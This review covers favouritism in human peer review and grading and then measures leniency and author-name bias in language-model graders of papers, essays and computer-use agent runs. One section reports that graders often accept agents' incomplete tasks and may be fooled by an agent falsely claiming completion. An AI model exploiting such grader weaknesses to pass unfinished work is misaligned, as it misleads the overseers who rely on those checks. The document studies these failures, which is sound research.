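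## Do teachers and peer reviewers favour authors they know or admire?

The pressures that inflate grades raise nearly everybody's marks. With favouritism, a grader may be lenient towards a friend or someone with a great reputation, but mark everyone else as usual.

The best evidence about reputation comes from peer review, in which researchers advise a journal or conference on whether to accept a paper. Reviewers can see who wrote the paper under single-blind review but not under double-blind review. Both systems are common, so experimenters can run them side by side.

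### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review, using a single finance paper. Two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written it. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the three most important groups, the invitation named no author, so a name could not affect who agreed to review. The manuscript then showed Smith's name alone, Inoua's alone or neither, and 313 reviewers in these groups reported on it.

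| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Huber and colleagues gave reviewers the same paper and assigned the author names at random, so differences in quality can't explain the results. Smith's name cut rejections by more than half, and Inoua's raised them by about a third. In log-odds, reviewers were about 1.2 more lenient for Smith and 0.7 more severe for Inoua.

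The reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all of them, even on whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Greenwald and Gillmore similarly found that students who expected high grades rated their teacher's handwriting more highly. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which people's good impression of one thing improves their judgment of other things associated with it. Huber and colleagues think it is a more likely cause than friendship or ambition, because few of the reviewers could have known Smith personally and the authors never learned who had reviewed them.

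The study used only one paper and one pair of names, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case of academic fame. The two names also differ in more than fame, so part of the penalty for Inoua could come from prejudice about where an author is from. The penalty is probably smaller in ordinary single-blind review, because when the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the disadvantage compared with anonymity was no longer statistically significant.

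### Hundreds of papers and more ordinary fame

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of names on 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search. They split the reviewers at random into a group that saw authors' names and a group that didn't, and assigned two reviewers from each group to each paper. They then predicted whether a reviewer who saw the names would give a positive score:

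$$\ln\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{not positive})} = 0.80\,q + 0.49\,(\text{famous author}) + 0.46\,(\text{top university}) + 0.74\,(\text{top company}) + \cdots$$

Here $q$ is the paper's quality in standard deviations, as judged by the reviewers who didn't see the names, and each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. A "famous" author had at least three earlier papers at this conference and at least 100 papers in total. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63 ($e^{0.49}$), a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A famous author would raise a 30% chance of a positive score to 41%, about as much as a 0.6 standard deviation increase in quality would.

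Average scores in the two groups were almost the same, so seeing authors' names did not make reviewers more generous overall. Reviewers who saw the names were more lenient towards famous authors, but they seem to have been somewhat harsher on everyone else.

There are two reasons to treat the multipliers with caution. First, reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to review, and those who saw names bid more for papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups reviewing a given paper were not quite comparable. Second, $q$ is a noisy measure, since two reviewers who didn't see the names agreed only modestly about the same paper (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, $q$ captures only part of their advantage, and the multipliers include the rest as if it were an effect of fame.

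Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided both problems at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see applicants' names or not, then randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers from each group. Reviewers who saw names gave students an average of 5.73 out of 10 and more senior applicants 6.26. Reviewers who didn't see names gave averages of 5.74 and 5.92. Because students' scores barely changed, seeing names seems to have made reviewers lenient towards senior applicants rather than harsh towards students. The gap between applicants from top-20 institutions and the rest was also about 30% smaller without names, but that change could be due to chance.

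The oldest large experiment of this kind ran for two years at the *American Economic Review*, where an editorial assistant removed the author's name from every other paper that arrived. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that referees were more critical and acceptance rates were lower when the name was removed. Blinding hurt authors outside academia and at near-top universities most (ranks 6 to 50, according to *Editorial favoritism in economics?*), and it largely didn't affect those at the top and lowest-ranked universities. In some groups the acceptance rate fell by more than 7 percentage points, according to the literature review *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (Snodgrass, 2006).

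Snodgrass places these middle groups in the grey area where editors most need good judgment. That is a reasonable guess, but a university's rank doesn't show how borderline a particular paper is. Referees may also have recognised the best-known authors even with their names removed, which would hide an effect at the top.

Some experiments have found little or no favouritism, or the opposite. Snodgrass describes a 1978 experiment in which a prestigious university's name on a manuscript had no significant effect on 68 volunteer reviewers. In a 1994 experiment with only 57 papers, authors with more publications got better scores mainly from reviewers who could *not* see their names. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared the two systems on 530 conference submissions. Showing names helped papers with more senior co-authors, but also papers whose first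 author was a PhD student, which is hard to reconcile with Uchida's result.

The best-known demonstration of status bias is weaker evidence than any of the large experiments. In 1982, Peters and Ceci took 12 papers by psychologists at prestigious departments and resubmitted them, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had already published them. Editors and reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, and reviewers disagree so often that the journals might have rejected some of those too. A later test at a machine learning conference, described by Tomkins and colleagues, suggested that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had accepted.

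### Does a good name predict good work?

A reviewer might reply that there is nothing wrong with trusting a Nobel laureate, because a laureate's papers are usually good. This argument has a precise form. Let $s$ be the reviewer's impression of a paper and $m$ the average quality of papers by authors of this kind. Under simple assumptions, the best estimate of the paper's quality is a weighted average:

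$$\hat q = w\,s + (1-w)\,m$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the variation in reviewers' impressions that comes from real differences between papers rather than from error. Suppose one group of authors writes papers that average 7 out of 10, and another group's papers average 5. Learning which group an author belongs to then shifts the estimate by $2(1-w)$, so the name should count for more when a reviewer can tell less from reading the paper. The shift is 0.4 points if $w$ is 0.8, and 1.2 points if $w$ is 0.4.

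Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination, and it could explain much of the preference for famous authors. If two reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores estimates $w$. At the web search conference that correlation was 0.38, low enough for a rational reviewer to rely heavily on the author's name. Doing so would still be leniency if reviewers were told to judge the paper, because having a famous author doesn't make the paper any better.

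But if reviewers were using names this way, their scores should predict a paper's later success better than scores given without names. Uchida looked up each submission's citations and publication status five years later and found no such advantage. The papers that reviewers who saw names would have selected were about as good as those chosen without names, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations. Pleskac and colleagues also found that both kinds of rating predicted eventual publication similarly. The lack of an advantage is stronger evidence because famous authors probably attract citations partly through their fame, which should have helped the reviewers who saw names.

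Uchida then ran a second experiment at the same conference, asking reviewers to predict each submission's citations and publication, how engaging the talk would be, and who would benefit from it. Most of the gap between students and senior applicants came from expectations about things other than the paper, especially the quality of the talk, and some came from mistaken beliefs about the paper. None of these beliefs explained the gap between institutions, which looks more like a plain preference for prestigious ones. This breakdown is less certain than the score comparison because it depends on a statistical model and on beliefs collected five years after the original scores.

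### Teachers who know whose work it is

*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 experiments involving 1,935 graders in total. In each experiment, graders received information about a student that was irrelevant to the work they were marking, such as the student's ethnic background, an educational difficulty, an unattractive appearance or poor earlier work.

Malouff and Thorsteinsson found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. If marks follow a bell curve, an average essay would get the same mark from a grader who hadn't seen the unfavourable information as an essay at the 64th percentile would get from one who had. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of information, or between primary school and university work. Nearly all the information was unfavourable, so the average is better evidence that graders are harsh on students with a bad label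 than that they are lenient towards favourites.

In a real classroom, the teacher knows the student. Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson (2011), in *Are Boys Discriminated in Swedish High Schools?*, had other graders re-mark a random sample of national tests in Swedish without seeing the names. The blind marks were 13% lower on average. There was no sign that teachers treated boys and girls differently, so they seem to have been lenient towards their own students in general. Personal ties would explain this, but so would a school's wish for good results. The re-marking can't separate these explanations because it changed the grader as well as removing the name.

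In *The Long-Term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-Stakes Tests*, Diamond and Persson (2016) examined which pupils benefit from lenient marking in Swedish national mathematics tests, which the pupils' own schools mark. More scores than expected fell just above the cut-offs for higher grades, a sign that teachers were adding a point or two for pupils who had just missed. Teachers tended to do this for pupils who had done worse than usual that day. Diamond and Persson found no favouritism by gender or immigrant background.

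Whether this is favouritism depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. In the formula above, the teacher has replaced the group average with the pupil's own record, which is much better evidence about the pupil. Raising the grade of someone who had a bad day may therefore make it a more accurate measure of what they know, but it is leniency if the grade is supposed to measure what they wrote on the test. A true correction for luck would also take points from pupils who had an unusually good day, but a cluster of scores just above the cut-offs suggests that teachers mostly correct upwards.

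The pupils who were given a higher grade were more likely to finish high school and start college, and they earned more at 23. Denning and colleagues found harm from teachers who were lenient across the whole scale. The results may differ because here only a few pupils got a higher grade, at a point where it gave them new opportunities.

### Personal ties

Reviewers tend to be kinder to people like themselves. Snodgrass cites a 1980 study of journals in the physical sciences, where referees at both major and minor universities were more favourable to authors at universities of the same rank as their own. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) reports more positive decisions when the reviewer and author share a gender, a country or a scientific lineage. In *What's in a name?*, Palan reports that Teplitskiy and colleagues found in 2018 that reviewers also gave more positive ratings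 to authors closer to them in professional networks.

None of these studies assigned the relationships at random. Researchers with the same training often agree about what good research looks like, so a reviewer who approves of a colleague's paper might have approved of the same paper from a stranger. The experiment at the web search conference was a cleaner test and found no significant favouritism towards authors from the reviewer's own country. But the estimate was imprecise, and sharing a country is a very weak tie.

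Many journals let authors suggest their own reviewers, and authors presumably suggest people they expect to be sympathetic. *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers Suggested by Authors or by Editors* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) compared reviewers suggested by authors with those chosen by editors at ten biomedical journals. The two groups wrote reviews of similar quality, but the reviewers suggested by authors were more likely to recommend publication. Both groups reviewed the same manuscripts, so differences in the papers can't explain this. It is unclear whether the reviewers were doing the authors a favour or liked that type of research.

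Signing a report also creates a relationship between reviewer and author, because the author will know whom to thank or blame. *Peer review and the publication process* describes a common belief that anonymity frees reviewers to be harsh. Two randomised trials of signed reviewing had different results. *Effect of Open Peer Review on Quality of Reviews and on Reviewers' Recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) found no significant change in recommendations at the *BMJ* when authors would learn the reviewer's name. *Open Peer Review* (Walsh, Rooney and colleagues, 2000) found that signed reviews at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* were more courteous and more likely to recommend publication.

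The closest ties are probably between students who grade each other. Ma, Riener and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers*, studied 2,386 students in a first-year economics course in China. The students chose their own project groups of five or six and then rated each member's contribution. A student's share of the group's mark was their average rating divided by the highest average in the group, so a student who averaged 85 in a group where the highest average was 90 would receive about 94% of the mark.

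This formula rewards collusion. If everyone gives everyone the maximum, every student keeps the whole mark, which is the best anyone can do. But a student who expects low ratings from the others has a reason to rate them low too, because that reduces the highest average in the group. Many ratings clustered at the maximum, although they were private, so groupmates could not check whether anyone had kept to an agreement. Ma and colleagues take this clustering as a sign of collusion, but some groups may have shared the work equally, and nobody independently measured who had done what. The course first required students to rate themselves and later forbade it, but each rule applied to a whole year's students, so comparing the years doesn't settle the matter either.

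### What should happen when a model sees the author's name?

A language model could show a halo effect even though it has no career to protect. Its training text includes a great deal of praise for famous people and institutions, which it could easily carry over to a new piece of work. It should therefore score the same work higher under a high-status name than with no name. If models resemble the human reviewers, the effect should be about 0.5 in log-odds for ordinary fame and perhaps twice that for a Nobel prize. The scores for originality, evidence and even presentation should rise together.

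The effect of an unknown author's name is harder to predict. It lowered the ratings of the finance paper, but students at Cosyne got the same scores with or without their names. An experiment on AI graders therefore needs a version with no name. Otherwise, if a famous author scores higher than an unknown one, we can't tell whether the grader was lenient to the famous author or harsh to the unknown one.

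An author's name should affect grades most when the quality of the work is hard to judge, such as when the work is a short summary, the grader knows little about the subject, or the rubric leaves much to taste. This prediction comes more from the formula for $\hat q$ than from direct tests on human reviewers. It needs to be checked in log-odds, because percentages exaggerate effects on borderline work.

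Knowing an author should make a grader somewhat more lenient, beyond the effect of the author's status, but the human evidence for this is weaker, so the prediction is less certain. An experiment could test it by keeping the author's name and reputation the same and varying only whether the grader has worked with that author before.

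## How generous are model graders when no one tries to influence them?

It helps to know how generous a grader is by default before testing how a famous name or a sad story changes its scores. Several recent studies have measured this by giving graders ordinary instructions and comparing their judgments with human judgments of the same work.

### Research papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. The human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When the models read only the text, they gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. When they also saw the papers' figures, Pixtral's averages rose to between 7.1 and 7.3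 and Qwen's to between 7.5 and 8.1.

When the models graded from the text alone, they were more than 3.5 points too generous to the worst papers but hardly too generous to the best. The problem is therefore mostly that they don't distinguish well between weak and strong papers.

The size of the gap is uncertain. ICLR's form only allows scores of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with 6 meaning just above the acceptance threshold, so its scores may not be directly comparable to those on a plain scale from 1 to 10. Alharbi also sorted the papers by their human scores, which exaggerates the human range because some papers were in the bottom group only through unlucky reviews. But neither problem explains why the models barely separated the groups.

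Alharbi then planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, and the models' reviews caught 12.1% of them (22.2% when the models were prompted to cross-check the paper). The models did best when the error was visible in a single sentence, such as a claim that a result was significant with a p-value of 0.08, when the usual limit is 0.05. Pixtral caught about 70% of these and Qwen between 17% and 28%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper when the paper's tables show it rising. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received. Alharbi didn't test human reviewers on the altered papers, so we don't know how many of the errors they would have caught.

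Other models also inflate scores at this conference, but by different amounts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports an average score of 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from both a Llama and a Qwen model. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. That gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and almost zero for the other two models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) finds that Llama-3.3-70B scored papers at three earlier conferences 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower at two of the three.

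In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had newer models score 300 papers on the official ICLR scale. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third as talks. The table shows the median scores.

| Papers | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
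| Posters | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talks | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4's and Claude's scores for rejected papers and posters didn't differ significantly from those of human reviewers, but both models gave the talks lower scores than people did. Gemini was lenient throughout, and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. Unlike the human reviewers, no model separated talks from posters, and none gave a 0 or a 10.

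*Style over Substance?* (2026) finds that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the human average than those of an additional human reviewer. This is fairly easy to achieve, because individual reviewers disagree a lot and a grader that avoids extreme scores will usually be near the average. Still, the best recent models don't show the large inflation that Alharbi found in two older ones.

### Computer-use agents

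A computer-use agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating a computer or phone. Developers often have another model read the record of each attempt and decide whether the agent succeeded. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 such graders on 1,019 attempts, of which 43% had succeeded. Three people had independently labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers had settled any disagreements. The graders saw the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

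Sun and colleagues plot each grader by the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it accepts. A grader on the diagonal is equally good at both. Most graders are on the lenient side, a few are close to the diagonal, and a few, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are on the strict side. The table gives examples, and its last column covers 284 hard attempts, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about.

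| Grader | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

In two-thirds of all the errors, the grader accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. This was the most common error for every grader, even the strict ones. The graders wrongly accepted three attempts for every one they wrongly rejected. The benchmark contains more failures than successes, but that imbalance alone would produce a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.

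Sun and colleagues think the graders rely too heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. When they removed the agent's thoughts and actions from the record, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same grader can. An agent that wrongly announces that it has finished could therefore fool a grader that doesn't check the screen. But removing the agent's account also lowered the graders' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, so the account is usually useful evidence. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim.

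### Feedback on faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found even greater leniency in a task close to teaching. They collected 366 faulty Python programs by high school students and had 14 models write feedback on them. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had spent about 200 hours checking the feedback from six of the models.

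Most of the 14 graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which gave wrong advice or described code that wasn't there. All of them missed more than a quarter of the invalid items. Each grader saw the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and had to list the mistakes before giving a verdict. Missing information or a lack of step-by-step reasoning therefore can't fully explain the errors.

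This problem is hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any grader. The gap between its acceptance rates for valid and invalid feedback was 1.8 in log-odds, compared with 2.1 for a grader that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini therefore had a stricter pass mark but doesn't seem to have been better at telling good feedback from bad, which suggests that some of the other graders' leniency came from lower pass marks.

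The graders also sometimes underestimated how much of the feedback was valid. In the largest error any grader made on a whole set of feedback, it estimated that 75.2% was valid when the true figure was 92.8%. The study covers one task, and its newest models date from 2025.

### From pass rates to true rates

Let $a$ and $b$ again be the shares of good and bad work that a grader accepts. If a share $\theta$ of all the work is good, then on average its pass rate is

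$$p = a\,\theta + b\,(1-\theta)$$

A grader exactly at the limits that Jain and colleagues report passes 96% of good work ($a = 0.96$) and 75% of bad work ($b = 0.75$). If a system is right half the time, this grader passes $0.96 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.5$, or 85.5%, of its work. A grader that accepts more good work or catches less bad work would pass even more. If a second system is right 70% of the time, its pass rate is 89.7%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2 because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $a - b$, which is only 0.21. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates on the full set of computer tasks, the measured gap would be 16 points. With Qwen3-VL-30B's rates on the hard set, it would be less than a tenth of a point.

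A very lenient grader can seem accurate if it only grades good systems. The six models whose feedback the experts checked were right between 86.5% and 95.4% of the time. The grader above would score the worst of them at 93.2% and the best at 95.0%. The second score is close to the true figure only because the few good items the grader rejects almost cancel out the bad ones it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect grader has a crossover point, below which it overstates a system's accuracy and above which it understates it. For this grader, the crossover is at about 95%.

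Solving the equation for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

A pass rate of 85.5% gives $(0.855 - 0.75)/0.21$, which is 50% again. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders. To estimate $a$ and $b$, a developer needs some work that people have already labelled good or bad.

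If $a = b$, the grader accepts good and bad work equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about quality and the formula divides by zero. If $a$ and $b$ are close but unequal, the formula magnifies small errors. With the grader above, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in $\theta$. By Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, estimating a true rate of 50% to within five points takes about 3,900 labelled examples with this grader, compared with about 640 for one that accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work.

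The formula can also mislead when a grader's error rates differ between the systems it compares. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw pass rates put it 12.7 points behind. The grader barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($a - b$ was 0.09) and did much better with Qwen's (0.38). Applying the formula with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% confidence interval that ruled out a tie. With separate rates for each model, the interval no longer ruled out a tie, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

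### Essays and clock drawings

Model graders are usually harsher than people when they mark school essays. The evidence is better for English essays than for the Brazilian ones. Sunkavalli tested 11 of the same models on 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. Every model marked lower than the people did on all four essay assignments. The average gap was between 12% and 31% of the scale, while the two human markers differed from each other by an average of about 1%.

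*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five freely downloadable models on almost 40,000 essays from three collections and found the same tendency. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored only 0.05 points below the human markers when it used a full rubric to give each essay a single score from 1 to 6. It was much harsher when it scored separate skills in essays by English learners. On a five-point scale, it scored grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) about a full point below the human markers, but cohesion only 0.12 points below. On another collection, it was slightly lenient about content.

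The models may seem severe partly because the human markers were lenient. Kucia and colleagues note that human markers routinely make allowances for a writer's age and first language. The prompts mentioned neither, so the models may have graded learners by the standard of fluent adults.

Some model graders are too lenient with the worst work and too severe with the best because they avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score it from 0 to 5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, didn't remove the tendency.

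Any imperfect grader will show some of this, because it can only score too high on a drawing that deserves a 0 and too low on one that deserves a 5. But image models that Zhang and colleagues trained on clock drawings used the end scores about as often as clinicians did, so graders don't have to avoid those scores on this task. A score of 3 or less counts as a sign of impairment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such scores to 72% of the drawings that clinicians had scored 4 or 5.

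A grader whose scores drift toward the middle will look lenient if most of the work is bad and severe if most of it is good. Sunkavalli found this pattern in the Brazilian essays, where the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Sorting essays by an imperfect human score creates some of this pattern by itself, so Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one marker's scores and compared the models with the other marker. The drift remained on two of the four assignments, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth, so model graders don't always drift toward the middle.

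### Which tasks and which models?

The same model can be lenient on one task and severe on another. The table compares four models that appear in more than one of these studies.

| Model | Research papers | Computer tasks | School essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Close to people | Lenient | Severe |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Close to people, severe on the best papers | Slightly lenient | Severe |
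| GPT-5.4 | Close to people or slightly severe | Balanced | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lenient | Not tested | Slightly lenient in Portuguese, severe in English |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of a grader whose leniency depends on the task. It was the harshest of the 12 models on the Brazilian essays, but on the computer tasks it passed a fifth of the failed attempts and nearly all the successful ones.

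Model graders are most lenient when they decide whether another AI system's work is correct or complete. They are usually severe on school essays, especially about grammar, and Sachdeva and Boudol found that they also judge hateful comments more harshly than the typical person does. Their leniency on research papers depends on the model. Stronger models are generally less lenient about computer tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, also errs on the strict side.

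A likely reason for the difference between tasks is that a grader can only penalise a fault it notices. It can find a spelling mistake or an insult just by reading, but it has to check one thing against another to find an unfinished task or a false claim about a table. Some details of the experiments fit this explanation. Alharbi's models were best at catching the misused p-values, which they could spot without checking the rest of the paper. The graders of computer-use agents caught planning failures, which are visible in the agent's written reasoning, more often than failures to read the screen properly. In the experiment with known benchmark answers, graders who saw the correct answer gave lower scores to wrong ones.

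None of these experiments was designed to test that explanation, and it can't explain some results, such as Gemini's high scores for research papers. But if it is mostly right, much of this baseline leniency differs from a teacher's, because a teacher who inflates grades usually sees the mistakes and passes the student anyway, while these graders often seem to miss them.

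## Do model graders score work differently when told who wrote it?

Most experiments find that telling a model grader the author's name changes its scores, usually by a small fraction of a point. The same small preference can look large or not show up at all, depending on how researchers measure it.

### Four texts and six filenames

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three current models with a very slight cue. The four texts, which Popov had written without AI and never put online, were an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an answer to an economics exam question and part of a popular book. None was very good, so the scores had room to rise.

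GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Only the filename varied. It was "Document", either alone or followed by a supposed source (Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each model scored each version of each text 152 times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 10,944 gradings. Popov had registered the hypotheses in advance.

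The difference between a named person and no name can be calculated from two of the registered comparisons, although none measures it directly. Let $S$, $C$ and $N$ be the average scores under Sergey, Chen and no name. Popov reports $C-\frac{S+N}{2}$ and $C-S$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\frac{S-N}{2}$, half of Sergey's advantage over no name. For Claude, that advantage is $2\times(0.073+0.050)$, or 0.25 points. The table shows the changes from the plain filename, calculated the same way.

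| Source in the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| An AI model (average of three) | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.16 |

All three models were more lenient when the filename named a person. This leniency mostly applied to any named person, since scores under Sergey's name were at most 0.05 points higher than under Chen's. The bottom row shows more sign of favouritism, because GPT and Gemini scored texts lower under an AI's name than under a person's. Claude raised scores by the same amount for AI names as for Sergey's. Popov's claim that Claude prefers AI labels to human ones rests on a comparison that averages Sergey's score with the lower score for no name.

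The effects on some single texts were much larger than the averages. Claude's bonus for Sergey came almost entirely from the chess overview, where it was about 0.8 points, and it was slightly negative on the exam answer. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen than under Sergey and the book extract 0.35 points lower, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Only GPT's bonus for Sergey was steady, at about 0.1 points on all four texts.

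With 152 repetitions, even tiny differences are statistically significant, but they come from only four texts, and another four might have produced different averages. Claude also gave one of three scores (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies. A shift of 0.25 therefore means that the name changed how often Claude gave each of these scores, not that every score rose a little.

How a text reaches the grader may affect the score more than the name does. Popov had to send the filename as part of the prompt, and there a "from Claude" label raised Claude's average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small check through a different system, the label barely changed the score for pasted text (5.57 and 5.58) and lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened a real file. Unlabeled scores differed by up to two points between these set-ups.

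### Human and AI authors

Popov's second experiment used 90 texts that the same three models had written from 30 briefs. Each grader scored every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, for 25,920 gradings in total. With more texts, the average preference for human names became very consistent. All three graders gave lower scores under an AI's name than under a person's, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. GPT and Gemini did so on all 30 briefs, and Claude on 26.

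Popov also split the variation caused by filenames into a part that was the same for every text and a part that depended on the text. The constant part made up about 63% of the variation for GPT and Gemini but only 18% for Claude. Subtracting an average "name bonus" from Claude's scores would therefore remove little of this variation.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found a much larger effect in an experiment that gave people and models the same task. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose the version that fitted the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct "human" and "AI" labels, and some saw those labels swapped.

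| | People choosing the AI's version | Models choosing the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points (0.56 in log-odds) and the models' by 34.3 points (1.44 in log-odds). The models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's reputation doesn't explain it. They showed it even when the choice was between an award-winning AI and an unnamed human.

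The grader has to pick a winner, and without labels the models were almost evenly split, so even a small effect of the labels could change many choices. But people faced the same forced choice between passages they rated almost as evenly, so this doesn't explain why the labels shifted the models' choices more than people's. *Label Over Logic? (2026)* reports that source cues biased people more than they biased models in judgments of logical fallacies, so the models' greater sensitivity may be specific to literary taste.

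Labels also affect graders that score one item at a time. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Eight scored a set about 0.2 to 0.5 points lower when the prompt attributed it to "another language model" than when it named no source. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no reliable change. Most of the ten raised their scores for sets labelled as their own. But Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which graders favoured experts, then humans, then language models, and put unknown authors last.

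### Institutions and publication records

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested whether model graders prefer authors from famous universities. They gave nine models 252 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, each with one invented author. They compared eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, with eight lower-ranked ones, such as the universities of Lagos and Rostock.

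All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions, but most scores didn't change. On papers that the conference had accepted, GPT-4o mini gave the higher score to the strong institution in 15.3% of comparisons and to the weak one in 6.2%. The other 78.5% were ties. Authors at the weaker institutions also had names typical of the countries where those institutions are located, several of which are in Africa, so nationality bias could explain part of the difference.

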